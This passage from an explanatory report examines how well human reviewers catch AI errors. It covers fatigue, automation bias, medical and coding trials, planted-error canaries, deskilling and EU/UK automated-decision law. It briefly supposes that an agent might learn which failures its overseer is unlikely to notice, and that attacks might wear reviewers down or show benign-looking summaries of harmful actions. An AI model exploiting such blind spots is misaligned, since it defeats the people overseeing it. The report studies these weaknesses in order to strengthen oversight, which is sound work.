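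This is why planted errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, are much more informative. After 50 prompts, testers in that experiment refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse 3% of all commands. These are different groups of people, but the comparison suggests that tired testers could barely tell a dangerous command from a routine one.

### Why do people approve errors?

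Researchers usually attribute missed errors to approval fatigue, which sets in after many routine requests, and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The two often occur together, but automation bias can affect even a reviewer's first decision.

Automation bias first came up in research on aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.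 Even these readers, who could see the images for themselves, followed wrong suggestions about half the time.

The best long-run data on fatigue come from a network of clinics in New York. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined how 112 clinicians responded to more than a million reminders about recommended care and over 300,000 drug alerts. They wanted to know whether clinicians ignore alerts because they have too much to take in or because they respond less to any alert over time. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less responsive, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over the following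 months.

Many uninformative requests at once may therefore wear people down more than long hours or the passing of time. The evidence on time is mixed, however. Ancker and colleagues cite another study, of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Reminders also differ from approvals, because ignoring a reminder leaves something undone, whereas clicking "approve" lets something happen. In both cases, though, not intervening takes the least effort.

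Fatigue can explain only part of Anthropic's result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. At most, it explains the later fall in refusals from 17% to 5%. Yan's experiment also gives no sign that somewhat fewer prompts make people more careful. Participants who answered only ten prompts blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than those who answered all 18. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody.

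Alertness can fade quickly even without many prompts. In some tasks set by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent's code failed the automatic checks, so the programmer could see that something was wrong. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups are small, and different tasks fell in different positions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

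An approval prompt can also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports of file damage partly to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Even an alert and sceptical user can make a mistake here, because they would have to open the file to see what it does.

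According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that deliberately wear reviewers down or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Catch rates measured on accidental errors would overstate how often reviewers stop such attacks.

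### What happens when doctors get wrong advice?

Medicine has the most careful experiments, because researchers can plant errors in the AI's advice and compare doctors who see them with doctors who don't. In a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

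*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored an average of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20), and 18 points for the leading diagnosis alone. These averages cover six cases, but both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the whole effect arose in the other three, the errors lowered scores there by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

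*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of similar design, with 72 physicians trained in AI, a newer model (ChatGPT-5.1) and errors in three of six cases. Cues about the likely accuracy of each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points, which implies that physicians without the cues were missing errors they could have caught. Training in AI does not seem to be enough protection, and neither do explanations. In a randomized study of 457 clinicians, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and images explaining the AI's reasoning gave no significant protection.

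In these trials the doctors wrote their own answers and used the AI as an adviser. A simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages is closer to approval in the strict sense. Four drafts contained a factual error or left out something important enough to harm the patient. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35% per draft. Between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

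Apparent evidence can make a wrong answer harder to reject. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. In 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and the AI offered a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random, so some of these questions may simply have been more confusing. Still, some reviewers who are given sources to check an output against may instead accept the output because a source looks relevant.

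Reviewers also don't always defer to the AI. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, an experiment with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind and more on their own judgement. Such reviewers would let fewer errors through but also reject more good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found both clinicians who accepted wrong recommendations and clinicians who dismissed sound ones.

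### When do people and AI do better together?

The experiments with planted errors show only how people handle bad output. To measure whether review helps overall, researchers compare how well the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together do on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 such experiments from 2020 to 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations they analysed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

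The differences here are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. They outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One research team used the same experimental design for two tasks, and combining people with the AI gave lower accuracy than the AI alone on one task and higher accuracy on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule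 the AI. The people judging hotel reviews could not tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, so they presumably overruled many that were right.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. They found the same pattern, with people working with AI beating people alone by 0.53 but falling short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments test the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

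Randomized trials with doctors are consistent with this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a large language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. However, physicians with AI showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

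In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help, but did not exceed the AI's own accuracy. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The losses were smaller still in lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI model. Their accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% they clearly adopted a wrong AI answer. These rates are far lower than those in the trials with planted errors, partly because they are shares of all observations, in most of which the AI gave no bad advice to follow. The dermatologists' 23 lost answers were 3% of all decisions, but 35% of the cases in which they had been right and the AI wrong.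 Figures like the 3% are more relevant to a company deciding whether to use a tool, and figures like the 35% are more relevant to judging the reviewer as a safeguard.

Review also works well on text from speech recognition. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It probably helped that errors were so common that nobody could assume a note was correct, that a misheard word often produces nonsense, and that a clinician who was in the room remembers what the patient said. Omissions are harder to find because there is no wrong text to notice. A reviewer has almost none of these advantages when checking a fluent draft with one wrong dose in a batch where nearly every other draft is right.

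The averages count all errors equally, but in an approval step some errors usually matter more than others. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having if they stop a fatal error. This is only true if reviewers notice dangerous errors more reliably than ordinary ones, and there is little reason to assume they do, given that the testers approved 910 clearly dangerous commands.

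### What is a signature worth?

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the errors stops 27 and approves 173, while one who catches 80% stops 160 and approves 40. If neither rejects any correct outputs, 1.7% of the outputs the first reviewer approves are wrong, compared with 0.4% for the second, but their approvals look the same in the records.

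The table applies several catch rates to this example, assuming each output takes six minutes to review, or 1,000 hours in total. The rates come from very different tasks, so the rows show how much the catch rate matters but can't be used to predict what a particular team would achieve.

| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Errors stopped | Errors approved | Hours of review per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
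| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 10 | 190 | 100 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 27 | 173 | 37 |
| 39% | Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 79 | 121 | 13 |
| 60% | Yan, a decision on every action | 119 | 81 | 8 |
| 80% | Assumed | 160 | 40 | 6 |

Reviewers also reject correct outputs. Yan's participants refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required. At that rate, a reviewer of the 9,800 correct outputs would reject 578 of them, nearly five for every error stopped. If each takes 30 minutes to redo by hand, that adds 289 hours to the 1,000 spent on review. The break-even calculation for approval therefore needs one more cost per output:

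probability that the output is correct × rate of wrong rejection × cost of a wrong rejection.

Suppose review and delay again cost €10 per output and a wrong rejection costs €30. With Yan's rates and errors in 2% of outputs, approval saves money when an error would cause more than about €980 of damage. If reviewers made no wrong rejections, the threshold would be about €840. The difference is modest because redoing the work is cheap. It would be much larger if a wrong rejection meant discarding usable medicine or delaying a patient's treatment.

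A reviewer who can change outputs may replace a correct one with a wrong one, which is worse than rejecting it. The dermatologists did this 23 times. If the reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate also spoiled 1% of the correct outputs, review would remove 27 errors and add 98, raising the total from 200 to 271. Even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors does more harm than good after spoiling more than about one correct output in 60, assuming that both kinds of error are equally serious. Reviewers may have spoiled more outputs than they fixed in the experiments where the AI was better than the person. As the AI improves, reviewers can spoil fewer outputs before review does more harm than good. If only 0.2% of outputs were wrong, the limit for the reviewer who catches 80% would be about one correct output in 600.

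## What makes an approval a real check?

To stop a wrong output, a reviewer must know enough to recognise the error, see the evidence that contradicts it, have time to compare the two, and be free to refuse. The reviewer must also still be paying attention when the error appears. Mitchell and colleagues complain that official rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it for every decision.

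### What does the reviewer need?

Knowledge of the subject protects against bad advice more than it increases the benefit of good advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment on reading medical images in which correct AI feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points, both among students and among all participants. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. The protection can also be limited to what a person knows well. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced programmers who rely too much on an agent when it writes code in a language they don't know.

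Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a program that Catalan officials use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. The program doesn't show officials this figure, so they probably don't know it.

Access to evidence helps if it makes checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* offers the untested hypothesis that ease of checking may explain why AI helps radiologists, who can look at a marked spot, more than it helps doctors with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching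 it.

Time is easier to verify than the other conditions, but it can only rule out a proper check, not confirm one. If a proper check takes six minutes, an approval after 40 seconds was too fast, but a reviewer could also take six minutes without checking properly. Stockton and colleagues add that critical reflection takes time, so reviewers need managers who accept the delay.

Managers can also punish refusals without meaning to. Suppose approving a draft takes six minutes, but rejecting it means filling in the record by hand for 30. A reviewer with a daily target could then approve five drafts in the time it takes to reject one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and not letting people who benefit from the output approve it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow wrong advice, or for disregarding available information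 if they reject sound advice. These arguments about incentives don't measure how many more errors reviewers would catch if refusing had no downside for them.

Judging by the data from the New York clinics, a company may improve reviewers' attention more by removing pointless requests than by shortening shifts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest specifying in advance what an agent may do without asking, and having software check whatever requires no judgement.

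### Does it help to judge first?

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. A common version hides the answer until the reviewer has recorded their own judgement.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) asked student teachers at a Chinese university to read 12 classroom scenarios and choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Some made their own choice before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw the advice first. The advice was wrong in half of the scenarios. In those, students who judged first got both the plan and the reason right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was right, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. That one-point difference could easily be chance, but the trial was too small to rule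 out a larger loss from judging first.

Whether judging first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If we take these figures at face value, judging first raises accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 1.0 point when the advice is right, so it raises average accuracy when more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. If only 2% of outputs were wrong, average accuracy would fall slightly. Judging first could still be worthwhile if the errors it stops are much more harmful than the loss of some good advice.

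The benefit of judging first can also disappear once the reviewer sees the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI system that contradicted the witnesses in the last case. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after. The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it. At that step, 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

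Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 ended up right, so the remaining 32 must have chosen the only other option, a "medium" probability of guilt. Software that keeps the first judgement and sends disagreements to a second reviewer would at least preserve the first reviewer's objection.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's seems to help less when the AI is better than the person. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a version of GPT-4 before or after making their own diagnosis. Those who consulted it before scored 85% and those who consulted it after scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did about 9% better. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either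 group, so the physicians had little bad advice to resist.

In the same trial, cases took 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did, a 9% difference that was not statistically significant. Excluding the six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 15% and significant. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis was influenced by the physician's answers, which it had received along with the case. Two opinions can be independent only if the software withholds each one from the other party until both are complete.

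Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of AI advice on assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a compulsory check can make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

Before seeing the draft, a reviewer of the nurse's report could answer one important question, such as whether the fainting counts as serious. Filling in all seventy fields first would mean doing the whole job by hand. If answering the one question took a minute per record, a company with 1,000 records a day would need almost three more reviewers.

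### Should the screen show the source?

Showing source passages beside each claim lets the reviewer check the claim without searching for the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The dermatology study also found that physicians often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

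A list of links leaves most of the work to the reader. Highlights in the source, as in the GPT-4 pilot, should save more time, but they mark only what the model found. If the model overlooks a second medicine in the nurse's letter, nothing on the screen draws attention to the omission.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to normal work. Still, it suggests that reviewers should read the whole source before the AI's highlights appear, even though this reduces the time saved.

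### Would breaks, rotation or written reasons help?

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long-running work among several people. Their position paper supports these measures with related research but doesn't test them on people approving AI outputs.

If a ten-minute break in every hour cut a reviewer's productive day from six hours to five, the company with 1,000 records a day would need 20 reviewers instead of 17. Anthropic's testers refused less often as their sessions went on, which makes it plausible that breaks would help, but even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Rotating staff between jobs loses less time where they already know both, but it may take specialists away from records that only they can judge.

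Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers answer a question, such as what evidence would change their mind, before a high-stakes approval. If each answer takes 30 seconds, asking for every record would add more than eight hours of work a day at 1,000 records a day, so it makes sense to ask only where an error could do serious harm.

People may also learn to give a reason without thinking. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that compulsory verification can become a formality, and Dong Yan's trial shows how. All the students had to choose a reason for their plan, yet those who saw wrong advice before making their own choice copied both its plan and its reason 47% of the time. Requiring reviewers to quote the sentence in the nurse's letter that supports the dose at least makes them look at the letter.

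The kind of question matters too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts with people judging an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Participants missed the fewest errors with the "Assumptions" prompt and the most with the "WhatIf" prompt. The effect was modest, and no other difference between the groups was statistically significant.

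### Do people check larger decisions more closely?

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands, and Anthropic suggests this is because they scrutinise plans more. If so, an agent might get better oversight by asking for approval less often, and for larger pieces of work at a time.

The gap could also arise without any extra scrutiny, because a plan contains many steps that a user might object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, and rejects the plan after a single objection. The chance of rejecting a 16-step plan is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real objections are not independent, and users don't have to reject a whole plan over a trivial command, but the calculation shows that the two percentages are not directly comparable.

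Timing may also matter. Users see a plan before the agent has done the work, when changing direction wastes little work, and they may reject it simply to explain what they wanted. Researchers could test whether plans get closer attention by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single permission request for others, then comparing how often people stop it.

Mitchell and colleagues favour grouping related actions into one logical unit of work that the user reviews as a whole. This gives the reviewer context that isolated commands lack, but errors are also easier to miss in a larger unit. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers reviewing finished work still missed most of the silent defects. Grouping also works only for actions that the software can hold or undo, so a batch can't usefully include an email the agent has already sent.

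### Does overseeing AI erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage outlasts any single session because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still take over in the rare and difficult cases. A programmer who mostly approves an agent's code writes less of their own and becomes less familiar with the project, so over time they become worse at judging the code.

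Hasty approval may reinforce itself through training, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading them closely, training may reward agents for producing more of these summaries and making them even easier to approve unread. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice.

Their remedies therefore go beyond the approval screen. They want employers to have reviewers regularly do the work without AI, teach them what errors to expect and how to notice their own fatigue, and reward careful review. They want developers to build in the pauses and questions described above. Mitchell and colleagues want several measures used together, including some that still work when the reviewer's judgement has declined, such as audits and scheduled breaks.

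They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a complicated plan. They also argue that better tools won't be enough, because no interface can fully make up for exhausting sessions or an unskilled reviewer. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that skill declines over the long run, and the evidence on that is mixed.

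The most discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced detection software. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

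In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said a heavier workload may explain the drop, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections: the patients differed between the two periods, the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

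In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors redirect their attention when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the tool fails, and they recommend periods of work with the AI switched off. The Polish researchers who ran the study reply that their work is hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

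A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI and in 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

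The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant to someone who approves AI output every day. But a long-term Japanese study, in which doctors also worked both with and without AI, found that detection did not decline. *Reply to Henry and East*, from the same team, urges caution, and Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over the study's three years could have hidden a loss.

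Short experiments show clearer effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 problems with AI help and then lost access to it. They then solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had worked without AI throughout. More people seem to have dropped out of the group without AI, which may exaggerate the gap. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews similar findings from mathematics, reading and programming, and concludes that they don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. In one of those experiments, with high-school students, a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm.

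In all these studies, people used AI to help with a task rather than approving its finished output. Specialists still practise part of the job if they compare each draft with its source, but practise almost nothing if they approve without reading. So skill loss may depend heavily on whether the approvals are real checks.

The precaution takes so little time that it is justified even on uncertain evidence. If each of the 17 reviewers did one record a week entirely by hand, at 30 minutes instead of six, the company would spend about seven extra hours a week, or 1.4% of its review time. Managers would also learn whether their reviewers can still do the work unaided.

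### What does a low rate of changes mean?

Companies often monitor how many AI drafts their reviewers change. Stockton and colleagues recommend doing so for reports of side effects, but warn that a low rate may mean either that reviewers are missing errors or that the model suits its task well. Reviewers who are missing errors may need training, whereas if the model suits its task, the company might let the system do more by itself.

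A rate of agreement can easily mislead. Officials using RisCanvi disagreed with the program only 3.2% of the time, though it was right about only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk. But the 18% figure leaves out the prisoners rated low-risk, and the officials may have been right to agree about many of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly, which a rate of agreement alone can't measure.

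The catch rate supplies what is missing. If every change corrects a real error, then

errors in the drafts = errors corrected ÷ catch rate.

In the GPT-4 pilot, specialists corrected an average of 2.4 data points per case. The table shows what this would imply at three assumed catch rates.

| Catch rate | Errors per case in the draft | Errors per case left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
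| 60% | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 8.0 | 5.6 |

A company can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the drafts, as in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries and propose that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Ten planted errors a day among 1,000 records would add about an hour of review, plus the time to prepare them. After 20 working days the company would have 200 results. If the team caught 60%, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. But each of the 17 reviewers would have seen only about 12 planted errors, so the margin for one reviewer would be nearly 30 points. The company could use a month's results to assess the team, but they would be a poor basis for judging an individual.

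The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If the company copies errors that reviewers caught in the past, it will select the ones that are easy to notice and so overestimate the catch rate. Errors that later audits or complaints revealed would make a harder and fairer test. The software must also keep every planted record out of the real database, even if a reviewer approves it.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the results to assess staff performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on spotting planted errors, which would raise the measured catch rate above the real one. Planted errors also don't measure how often reviewers introduce mistakes into correct drafts. To measure that, a second specialist has to compare a sample of the reviewers' changes with the original sources.

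## When does the law require a person to decide?

Some laws on automated decisions require a person to make the decision, some require only that a person be able to intervene, and others let the person affected ask for a human review. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. If the law requires a person to decide, the bank can't refuse until an employee has considered the application. If an employee only has to be able to intervene, the software can send out refusals without approval while the employee monitors it. If applicants have a right to human review, a refusal stands unless the applicant asks for a review.

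The law requires a person to approve each output only when it imposes a duty to decide. A power to intervene or a right to review allows decisions to take effect without anyone looking at them, although a company can still choose to have people approve every output.

### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person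 obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22, though worded as a "right", is a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. A person must therefore take part in every decision the article covers unless an exception applies, in which case review on request can be enough.

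The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors it used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

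The CJEU tested three conditions and held that calculating the score can itself be the decision. The term "decision" was broad enough to cover a calculated probability that somebody will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced this probability automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the referring German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

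The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it lacked the information. A company could then avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from someone else. The CJEU therefore treats a score as an automated decision when the agency's clients give it a determining role.

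So having a bank employee sign the refusal doesn't necessarily help. But the fact that loan officers follow low scores in "almost all cases" is ambiguous evidence, much like the 97% of prompts that programmers approve. The officers may never look any further, or they may look and agree. The judgment doesn't settle how much the bank must consider independently before the score no longer plays a determining role.

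The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the original wording still applies.

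### What has the UK changed?

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) with Articles 22A to 22D, which commencement regulations brought into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to software, provided they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

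Software still may not make a decision alone if it uses any sensitive data, unless the person affected explicitly consents, or a contract or the law calls for an automated decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Organisations also can't automate significant decisions if their legal basis for using the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose that the law has approved in advance.

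The new text counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interpreted this phrase in draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* Under the guidance, a person should review each decision before the organisation applies it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. Spot checks aren't sufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either.

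An organisation that wants to stay outside these rules therefore needs a human in the loop in the strict sense. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness. If the human resources manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, the decision is the manager's.

Many employers believe they meet this standard when they don't. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, examined how employers use tools that score job applicants. Most thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. In one case study, the tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked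 the button. The law can therefore treat two applicants for the same job differently, because only the one who scores well gets a human decision.

The ICO lets employers either give every candidate meaningful consideration or automate the decision and provide the safeguards, including review on request.

How much does review on request achieve? The share of wrong refusals that it corrects is

share of wrongly refused people who ask × share of their cases that the reviewer puts right.

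Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 people, 20 of them ask for a review, and the reviewer corrects 70% of those cases, or 14. A reviewer who checked every refusal before it took effect would correct 39, even if they caught only 39% of the errors, as in the test of programmers reviewing finished code. Review on request would match that only if at least 56 of the 100 people asked for it.

It also takes much less time, since nobody reviews the refusals that people accept. The 70% may be realistic too, because people who object can point to the mistake and supply facts that the software never had. But this only works if people know that software made the decision, suspect that it is wrong and have the energy to object. The reviewer also needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", according to European guidance that the ICO quotes in an earlier post on these safeguards.

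### What does the EU AI Act require?

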